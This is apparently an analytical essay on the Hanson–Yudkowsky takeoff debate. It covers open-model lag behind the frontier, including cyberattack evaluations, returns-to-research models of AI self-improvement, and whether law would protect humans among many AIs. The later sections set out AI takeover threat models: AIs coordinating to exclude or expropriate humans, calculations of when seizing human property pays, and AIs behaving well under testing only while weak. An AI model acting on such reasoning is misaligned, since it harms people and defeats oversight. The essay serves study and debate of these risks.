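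*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' skill in cyberattacks. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it has fewer tests of that kind.

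Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, produced a third estimate using data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that Mozilla found a delay of about 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's figure.

| Comparison | Measured by | Delay |
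|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, many tests | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyberattacks | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, length of task | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 4.4 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

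There is less agreement about the trend. AISI found a delay of six to ten months for open models from most of 2025, so the gap on cyberattacks has narrowed. Epoch AI's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the gap on its index has widened slightly. Mozilla also compared benchmark scores. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the closed models' lead fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then grew to 3.3. These figures don't support an executive quoted in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, who expects that soon "there won't be a gap at all".

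### How the gains spread

The best recent example of a deep insight is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later and published the weights. DeepSeek's chatbot was also the first consumer one to show its full reasoning, so rivals probably had little of o1's reasoning to copy. If the reasoning model was the first of Hanson's twenty insights, OpenAI had it to itself for only four months and would have needed to find the next ones very quickly to stay ahead.

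A four-month lag is not unusual. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measured how far various open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models at release. According to a Japanese summary of his work, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026.

Training one model on another's outputs, which developers call distillation, is harder to document. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports complaints that Chinese laboratories do this with American models. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for that gap. This is plausible, because a distilled model can learn only from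 the answers the original gives, and American firms try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. But the large American advances in offensive cyber tasks dated only from April, so Chinese models had not yet had the time they usually take to catch up.

NDTV also reports the view that Kimi K3 shows Chinese firms are no longer simply copying. The measured delays don't show whether rivals copied an advance or discovered it independently. The difference matters for locality because a firm can stop rivals from copying its model by keeping it off the market, but it can't stop them from having the same idea.

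Hanson argued in 2014 that a project which hides its work gives up the income from selling it. Today's closed firms largely avoid this tradeoff by selling a model's answers while keeping its weights secret. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, closed providers took 96% of the revenue from May to September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures reported by Tom's Hardware. But rivals can train their own models on any answers these firms sell. To prevent that entirely, a firm would have to stop selling its best model and give up the income from it.

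### Withheld models and computing power

All these delays are measured on models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading firms sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons, so the real gap may be larger. If a firm uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, rivals who match it four months after release are seven months behind what the firm has in-house.

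Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows that private access to a model can matter. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), selected partners were using it to find software flaws before its public release. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced it, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. But AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber skill in April from both Mythos Preview and a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

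AI projects differ far more in computing power than in test scores. In Epoch AI's table, xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) scores 147.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) scores 146.5, although xAI used an estimated 120 times as much computation in training. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, the follower nearly matched the leader's score five months later with about a twelfth of the computation.

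Matching a model's score costs less than running the model on a large scale. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for it uses at least 64 specialised chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla describes such models as open but not runnable by most people who have them. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. Access to chips would matter more if AI systems took over AI research. If two laboratories had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies to do research.

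### A handful of firms

Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States. The lead has passed among a few very large firms, which don't closely resemble either the small team in a basement or Hanson's broad community of developers. Unlike the small team, each needs enormous amounts of hardware and has rivals only weeks behind. Unlike in Hanson's community, only a few firms can produce the best general model, though hundreds can sell products based on AI and followers can win at particular jobs. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

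J. Storrs Hall, who wrote Beyond AI, had expected something closer to this. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he recalled predicting that AI would start to work, people would notice, and money and talent would pour in, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. In his account, growth can speed up without anyone keeping a secret, because early success attracts investors whose money leads to further progress.

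With only four or five firms at the front, one that stops releasing its models could change the race, particularly if it has the most chips. In a wide economy, a single firm that stops sharing hardly affects the rest. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in November 2008, in a comment on a post by Hanson. He argued that even if several projects shared everything they knew up to some moment, one of them would make the next discovery, and that discovery might be enough to give it the option of taking over. A project could also stop sharing but keep watching the others' open work while it built up private advantages.

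Whether one project could pull away from the rest depends on how fast it could use its advantage. On 30 November Hanson wrote that the key difficulty with Yudkowsky's scenario was a timescale "so much shorter than team lead times and reaction times". Evidence since 2023 gives a reasonable idea of lead times, at least for public models. A follower four months behind is unlikely to be permanently defeated if the takeoff lasts ten years, but it may have no time to respond if the takeoff lasts three weeks.

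When progress runs at 15 points a year, a follower four months behind the leader trails by 5 points. If progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, the gap would be 50 points, more than the 33 that separate the original GPT-4 from GPT-5.5 Pro. If followers also became ten times faster at catching up, the gap would still be 5. Their own AI systems would help them reproduce the leader's ideas sooner, so the delay would probably shrink. But they would be relying on older models, and any follower short of chips would still have to wait for more to be made and installed.

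## How strong must the self-improvement loop be?

Followers trail the leading AI firms by about four months. How much this lag matters depends on how strongly an AI's improvements feed back into the research that produces the next ones. Good was sure that this feedback would cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it need not cause one if ideas become harder to find as a field advances. The remaining problems may get harder faster than the AI gets better at research.

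### The returns-to-research model

Economists and AI researchers now usually study this contest with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Yudkowsky had sketched equations of the same general kind in 2008. A simple version for AI has two quantities. Software efficiency, *A*, is how much useful thinking a fixed set of chips can do. Cumulative research, *C*, is all the research anyone has done on the software so far. An exponent, *r*, links them:

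A = Cʳ

Economists call *r* the returns to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the research doubles the efficiency. If *r* is 2, efficiency quadruples, and if *r* is 0.5, it rises by only 41%. Once AI does all the research, the pace of research is proportional to how much thinking the chips can do:

dC/dt = kA

Here *k* is a constant. Better software does research faster, and more research makes the software better.

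Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and *r* is 1.2. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r), or about 1.78, times as much research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so the research goes twice as fast. The next doubling takes 12 × 1.78 ÷ 2, or about 10.7 months, and the one after that takes 9.5. Each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so the total never exceeds about nine years, however many doublings there are. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the last, which is more than doubling the research speed can offset. The next doublings take about 16 and 22 months.

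| r | Research per doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3 | No limit |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 9.2 years |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 12, 8.6, 6.2, 4.5 | 3.6 years |
| Infinite | The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |

The bottom row matches the runaway version of the imaginary laboratory described earlier, and the row for *r* = 1 matches the version that doubled once a year.

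An accelerating loop can therefore still take years. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes more than a week until 35 have passed. By then, efficiency has risen more than thirty billion times and 98% of the nine years have gone by. Some physical limit would presumably stop the process long before that. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole series takes at least two years, however large *r* is. With *r* at 1.9, the whole rise would take three weeks only if the first doubling took about six days. Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" therefore requires a very fast start as well as strong feedback.

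Even a loop that is losing strength can start fast, though. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months with human researchers. Forethought also expects that the first AI able to replace those researchers could run in orders of magnitude more copies than there are leading human researchers. If this made research ten times faster at once, the first doubling would take 18 days. With *r* at only 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last, but there would still be about seven in the first year, equal to three and a half years of progress at the old pace.

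According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Forethought's Tom Davidson thought the most likely result was three years of progress in one year, and that ten years in one was possible. The threshold at *r* = 1 determines whether growth keeps accelerating, but people could experience a year of very unusual change whether *r* is above or below it.

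The value of *r* also affects how much a lead matters. If a rival follows the leader's exact path four months behind, then in the example with *r* at 1.2, the leader's software starts out 1.24 times as efficient as the rival's. It is 2.5 times as efficient when two of the nine years remain, and 64 times as efficient when four months remain. With *r* at 0.7, the same delay gives the leader a 33% advantage at the start, which shrinks to 6% after ten years. Hanson's expectation that nobody gets far ahead is much more likely to hold if *r* is below 1.

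### Estimates of *r*

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each new improvement to measure how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, then compares them with the number of tests the developers had run. It estimates *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1.

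The researchers also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of software for solving mathematical problems. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but none was statistically significant. For each field, they had only a single average growth rate for the software and a count of the people publishing on it. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight, which seems right given the data, although improving a chess engine may not be much like improving a language model.

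In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). For language models, the entire 90% range was above 1.

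The result changes with a different measure of effort. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget. Total effort then grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the efficiency of language models grew about threefold, which gives an *r* of about 0.96.

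| What improved | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Three fields of AI | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Language models | OpenAI's computing power and staff | About 0.96 |
| The American economy | Research across the economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |

Each of these measures leaves something out. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models borrowed from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's inputs misses the academic research it builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic resources grew more slowly than those of the companies. If so, total effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, and the true *r* is higher. Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The figures for computer vision show how efficiently developers can train a system, but the loop depends on how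 many AI researchers a given set of chips can run.

The rate of progress in software is in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues take *r* to be about 1, because software efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year if it includes everything developers do after the initial training. With that figure and the other two growth rates unchanged, *r* is 2.1.

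The model is also untested under these conditions. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, not by a factor of a thousand. His fuller version includes a parameter for how well researchers work in parallel. If doubling the researchers raises the pace of work by only 41%, the nine-year series in the example takes nearly 18 years. The most common estimates of *r* are close enough to 1 that such details determine the outcome.

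### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, which need chips, but the simple model treats research as pure thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products. Experiments took most of the rest. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

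Ho and Whitfill made a simple correction for this. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and thinking for one-third, doubling the thinking raises the total by only 26%. The effective *r* is then a third of the estimate, so 1.9 becomes 0.63 and all their estimates fall below 1. To keep accelerating on fixed hardware, the loop would need an uncorrected *r* above 3.

This correction still allows unlimited thinking to produce unlimited progress. Many economists expect a ceiling instead, and they describe it with the CES formula that Hanson used to join farming to industry. Let *x* be thinking and *y* be computing power:

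Research effort = (½xᵃ + ½yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is negative, neither input can replace the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through the case where *a* is −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times faster, because xᵃ approaches zero as *x* grows, leaving 2⁵, or 32, times the original effort. This ceiling is very sensitive to *a*. It is below six times at −0.4 and about a thousand times at −0.1.

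In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, thinking can replace computing power, so there is no ceiling. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI systems, progress requires both, so there is a ceiling.

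The two results differ because nobody knows how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models, a fixed stock of chips can run many experiments. If ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers need tests close to full size, and the same chips can run only a few at a time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* accepts that the limited data seem to rule out an explosion through software alone if experiments must grow in step with the largest models, though it is unclear whether they must.

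Forethought mainly replies that better algorithms also let experiments use less computation. If an improvement halves the computation a test needs, the same chips can run twice as many tests. This argument has some merit, but Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that part of the past gain in efficiency appears only at large scale. They cite one estimate that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If the number of chips stayed fixed, developers might find excellent algorithms that they couldn't yet use. Or they may have found that kind of algorithm in the past only because they expected to have more chips every year.

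A ceiling would not necessarily prevent a sudden takeoff. If research went 30 times faster, efficiency that used to double every six months would at first double every six days. Diminishing returns would then slow progress, because adding more or better AIs would no longer help. Progress could closely resemble Yudkowsky's scenario for a few weeks, then stay slow for a long time until new chips arrived.

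Experiments also take time. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for results. Some discoveries have to come one after another, and training a new model can take months. Better algorithms could shorten training, but developers often use them to train a larger model instead.

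Tasks that only people can do may be a tighter limit than chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many different tasks, none of which can fully replace another. In this model, greater efficiency gives a laboratory more AI workers for the tasks they can already do, but only greater capability reduces the share of tasks left to people. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a barely coherent language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. The simple model counts copies, so it may be of little use for predicting what happens when the copies also become smarter.

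AI might also speed up only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that relies on two processes whose costs add together. If each accounts for half the cost and AI makes one free, efficiency only doubles. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially where an AI can easily check whether a change has worked. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts friction everywhere, since adding agents to a problem also adds repetition and waste. On that view, progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

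### What the laboratories reported in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work for laboratories to publish figures about it. Cunningham and colleagues bring together the main ones:

| Finding | Whose figure |
|---|---|
| Engineers surveyed estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive | Anthropic's own |
| Code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and spring 2026 | Anthropic's own |
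| Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic's own |
| The share of research computing power spent on running coding AIs rose 100-fold in six months | OpenAI's own |
| Technical workers surveyed estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times | METR's, from workers' own estimates |

None of these figures measures how fast laboratories make discoveries. More lines of code may not mean more good ideas, and OpenAI's figure measures only the company's spending on AI labour. People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. An experiment in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

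Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic's survey to check whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. Doubling software efficiency raises an AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, or the next round of improvement will be slower than the last. They estimate that each point must increase research effort by 15%, or nearly 17% with compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's whole research effort about 15% more productive.

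They estimated the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Meeting the requirement would have taken an almost twelvefold rise in research effort. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

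The true figure could well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very probably too high, and it applies to engineers' own work, which is only part of research. If thinking makes up a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, even a real fourfold gain would add only 3% per point. The calculation also combines engineers' reports about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

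However, the 9% is an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the last four of the 16 points, the recent gain was about 19% a point, which is above the requirement. The requirement also depends on *r*. If *r* is 2.1, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, the loop needs only about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. The evidence leans towards the loop still being too weak, but it doesn't rule out that the loop is strong enough.

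Two METR staff members who co-wrote the paper say much the same in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want laboratories to publish their spending on staff, experiments and AI labour, since outsiders have almost no data on AI labour.

Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers random amounts of computing power and measuring how much they discover. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* gives a reason to doubt that this would settle the question soon. Today's AIs can't do every part of the research, so any experiment with them will show diminishing returns, even if an AI that could do every part would keep accelerating. This objection is fair, and it also applies to the 9% estimate.

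Forecasts vary as much as the estimates do. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that the rate of growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions, was 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. These are different events, since an AI could build its successor without the rate of growth tripling. Formal models also rely on guesses. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) complained that half the inputs to one of its main estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess.

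### Fast growth without a lone winner

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a position between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He expected explosive growth but no sudden winner, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is fairly good at it, and firms everywhere will already be using it when the excellent one arrives. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but a doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, far above what Moll and Imas consider plausible in the next decade.

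Yudkowsky argued with Christiano about this online in late 2021, saying that AI could cross a decisive threshold before the wider economy had changed much. The returns-to-research model doesn't support one view over the other. Its curve has no jumps, even when *r* is above 1, so progress can be continuous and still become very fast. The model also leaves out people who might use early AI for something other than AI research.

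Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which Christiano's forecast would fail. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help an AI improve software, from broad ones, which help it do other valuable work. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own, since an AI can quickly check whether a change has made a program faster. The laboratory would then have an extraordinary AI researcher while the rest of the economy grew much as before. They think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad in the near term, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's doubts about an economic warning.

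In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, described another route to explosive growth. They thought output might grow by about 30% a year once AI could do most human work, though they didn't think anyone should be very confident of this. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can produce about twice as much. At present an economy can reinvest its income in tools and factories but can't use it to make more workers. If it could build workers too, it could expand both at once. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reports an Epoch AI model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would be enough for 30% annual growth. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about two years and eight months.

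This route doesn't require *r* to be above 1. In its simplest version, any new ideas make growth accelerate, because the numbers of workers and machines are already growing exponentially without them. Epoch AI likewise considers the case for explosive growth much stronger when hardware and software improve together than when only software improves. Returns to hardware research also look high. By 80,000 Hours' figures, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while computing power per chip rose a millionfold. That implies an *r* of about 4.8, several times higher than the estimates for software.

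The two routes can also reinforce each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. An infinite result means the equations leave out some limit, but it also shows that the software loop may need little automation elsewhere to keep going.

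Physical loops are slower because someone has to build the factories, power stations and robots. 80,000 Hours reports that some people expect an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months, driven by algorithms, while others expect a gradual acceleration over five to 20 years, driven by chips and robots. Local opposition could also slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents protested.

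A slower explosion spread across chipmakers, builders and power companies sounds much more like Hanson's future than Yudkowsky's. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that an economic loop can also run inside a single firm, where better models bring in revenue to buy more chips for the next ones. Rivals would have to pay for their own chips, even if they can copy a good idea within a few months. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold.

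## Would trade and law protect people among many AIs?

Even if no AI project got far ahead of the others, AIs as a group could still leave humanity behind, as Yudkowsky had warned Hanson. Settling the question of locality therefore would not settle the debate. Hanson expected trade and law to protect people among many AIs, while Yudkowsky expected the AIs to agree among themselves to shut people out.

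### Hanson's argument from shared institutions

In late November, Hanson warned in *Total Tech Wars* against treating a new technology as a war that one side must win completely. A group that believes it is in such a war refuses to share or trade, and its rivals may then have to do the same, so the belief can cause the war. He wrote that most conflicts in modern society take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely do others much harm.

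Hanson did not think peace depended on shared values. In "Wrapping Up", posted on 7 December, he wrote that he raised his own children because they shared his values, but taught other people's because someone paid him to. He would let a neighbour keep pit bulls only if the neighbour could pay for any harm they did. He thought AI developers should likewise have to show they could pay for harm, perhaps by buying insurance. He expected worried insurers to test the AIs and slow development where necessary. He thought emulations would spare people mainly because exterminating them would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the emulations.

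Hanson explained this threat in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, with an example from his 1994 essay. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they would have to worry that blond people might be next. Workers could also take everything that retirees own. Organising this would take a lot of resources, and one success would make the next attack easier, so everybody would have more to fear. Retirees also have friends and relatives everywhere, who would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

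As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. AIs will have disputes with one another, and will need law and property rights to settle them without fighting.
2. People will hold their lives and property under the same law.
3. AIs that break this law to rob or kill people will weaken their own protection, because any group of AIs could be the next victim.
4. Losing that protection would cost the AIs more than people's property is worth.

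Therefore, AIs will leave people alone, whether or not they care about them.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson recommended that people and robots keep the peace with each other through the same institutions they use among themselves. He didn't take it for granted that they would share the same laws.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on "Wrapping Up". For AIs with no inborn regard for people, he wrote, cutting people out of the system would be "a trivial coordination problem" with a huge benefit. His argument is:

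1. AIs as a group will become so much faster and more capable than people that people will have nothing to offer them.
2. AIs that don't care about people will have better uses for what people own.
3. These AIs can agree to exclude people and still keep their agreements with one another.

Therefore, unless their makers get them to care about people, AIs will exclude people even if no single AI dominates the rest.

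Yudkowsky thought that a sense of honour holds the human economy together, and that truly selfish people would need far more policing. Hanson replied in "Are AIs Homo Economicus?" that economists understand well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that the extra policing would be modest. Yudkowsky then explained that his claim about policing applied to selfish creatures with human attention spans. He thought AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems, because an AI could watch all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers.

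Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected that selfish AIs could keep the peace with one another. They disagreed about whether AIs could break laws that protect people without making one another feel unsafe.

The historical evidence for Hanson's view is weaker than his example of the retirees suggests. Workers expect to grow old, so when they protect retirees they also protect themselves, but no AI expects to become human. For centuries, slave-owning societies enforced contracts between free citizens while denying slaves any rights. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that violence is more common between separate groups, and that slaves have rebelled. He concluded that emulations should live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, and that treating them as property would be especially unwise.

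Peter Salib takes up the same idea in episode 44 of AXRP (2025), arguing that AIs would be less likely to attack people if they could make contracts, own property and sue. Such rights would give AIs something to lose in a war with people. But the rights would do less to stop AIs that had become much stronger than people from taking away people's rights while keeping their own.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a former doubter of Hanson's argument who had come to partly accept it, starts with a simple calculation. Creatures able to take people's property would seem to gain by doing so if the property is worth more to them, after the cost of stealing it, than what people would produce with it. Hanson argues that this cost includes the damage to the thieves' own security. Suppose people own 1% of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. If taking the 1% carried a 2% risk of a breakdown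 in which the AIs lost everything, their expected loss would be about twice their gain. If they could reduce the risk to 0.1%, perhaps by inspecting one another's code to make sure that the seizures would stop at humans, their gain would be about ten times their expected loss.

In "Two Visions Of Heritage", on 9 December, Hanson conceded that he expected nobody to enforce a legal system that gave most future income to a few "ancients", meaning survivors from an earlier era. He thought future people probably would enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, and that these would give even unproductive ancients a tiny share of an enormous income, which would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky reasonably asked how, exactly, a poor majority of AIs would replace a legal system that favoured the ancients. Hanson's concession was risky because a process that lets AIs cancel a large claim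 might also let them cancel a small one. He could answer that a small claim isn't worth the trouble. If people owned only 0.01% of the world's wealth, even a 0.1% risk of a breakdown would outweigh the gain from taking it, though people would then be safe partly because they owned so little.

A more recent defence of Hanson's argument is that AIs may not think of themselves as one side. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* pointed out that clever people could in principle band together against everyone else, but they have little sense of belonging to a group and few interests in common. Anyone who plots a takeover must also tell possible allies, any of whom might reveal the plot. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs from rival firms would unite automatically, but the argument is weaker for copies of one model, which start with the same training.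 In 2026, investigators found many agents of one developer acting together, which fits the description of neither a market nor a single mind.

### Contracts or values

In Hanson's economic framing, an AI's values matter about as much as a trading partner's tastes. *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree looks for low prices, good company and safety from theft, and doesn't check surveys of the inhabitants' values. On this view, robots could want almost anything as long as they respected property and got what they wanted by trading.

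A commenter wondered why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law would not give them other good values too. A robot that obeys only because somebody might punish it will stop when the threat ends, so lasting obedience requires the robot to value the law, which means people are relying on its values after all. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that an AI that wanted people to have good lives would be far better for them than one that only traded with them.

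In Yudkowsky's agentic framing, no court or police force is strong enough to punish the AI, so the AI's values are the only safeguard. He described to Hanson an unfriendly AI that alone possessed nanotechnology. It could get 10 units of whatever it valued by sharing and trading, or 1,000 by taking over the universe. Yudkowsky thought it would obviously take over. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion is reasonable for an AI that nobody can resist. If there were many AIs, each would have to subtract what it would lose by fighting the others, and the choice would no longer be obvious.

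The difference also affected what each man wanted developers to do. On 5 December, in "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson described the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers who invest in the warring nations of the First World War. A banker whose nation is threatened can fight or buy control of the attacker. Hanson thought AI projects could likewise buy shares in one another, so the losers of a race would still gain from it. He distinguished the question of how the winning project would treat the others from the question of whether an AI would turn on its makers, and Yudkowsky said at once that he was worried about the AI.

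Hanson thought the main danger there was overconfidence. He expected that if every project understood the risk, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow development enough to keep track of it. Yudkowsky replied that testing isn't enough, because an AI that has become far more powerful is no longer in the conditions its makers tested it in. He wanted a mathematical guarantee that an AI could modify itself a billion times without changing its final goals. Hanson asked why testing an AI near human level should reveal nothing about how it would behave later. Such tests would presumably reveal something, but an AI too weak to win a fight has good reason to behave well whatever it wants.

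Each also saw a danger in the other's solution. Hanson warned that many people would treat an attempt to build an AI to take over the world as an act of war, even if its makers said it would be kind. In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton (a single decision-maker at the highest level) "obviously abhorrent". He expected rival powers to waste most of the universe's resources on attack and defence, and he feared that nobody could stop a sadist from torturing vast numbers of captive minds in private.

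Hanson and Yudkowsky partly agreed. If AIs improved too slowly for one to take over, Yudkowsky wanted emulations to set up a constitution under majority control. That is a legal solution, but it needs an enforcer stronger than any party to a dispute. Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose which kind, but he was wary of the war that creating one might require.

### Hanson's case in 2023

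Hanson returned to the subject after ChatGPT's release, starting with *AI risk, again* in March 2023. He admitted that some AI-run organisations would suffer something like a coup, but he expected humanity as a whole to do fine as long as each organisation was only a small part of the world. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that this describes a world in which superhuman AIs exist and have not killed everyone, which is the point in dispute. The objection is fair, although Hanson had separate arguments against both a lone takeover and a joint one.

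Hanson gave a longer account in April 2023, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* He thought the most likely future was "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs, and competition and liability make the AIs behave. He said that people seldom break the law or start "grabby" revolutions, in which a coalition seizes everybody else's assets, because they fear punishment, social disapproval and becoming the next target. Economists, he said, don't see altruism as the main reason.

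Hanson also advised against enslaving AIs that might resent it. Because AIs are easy to copy, he expected competition to push their wages down to little more than the cost of running them. An owner would earn almost nothing from a slave AI, so setting it free would cost little. People would do better to own other things, such as land, energy and patents.

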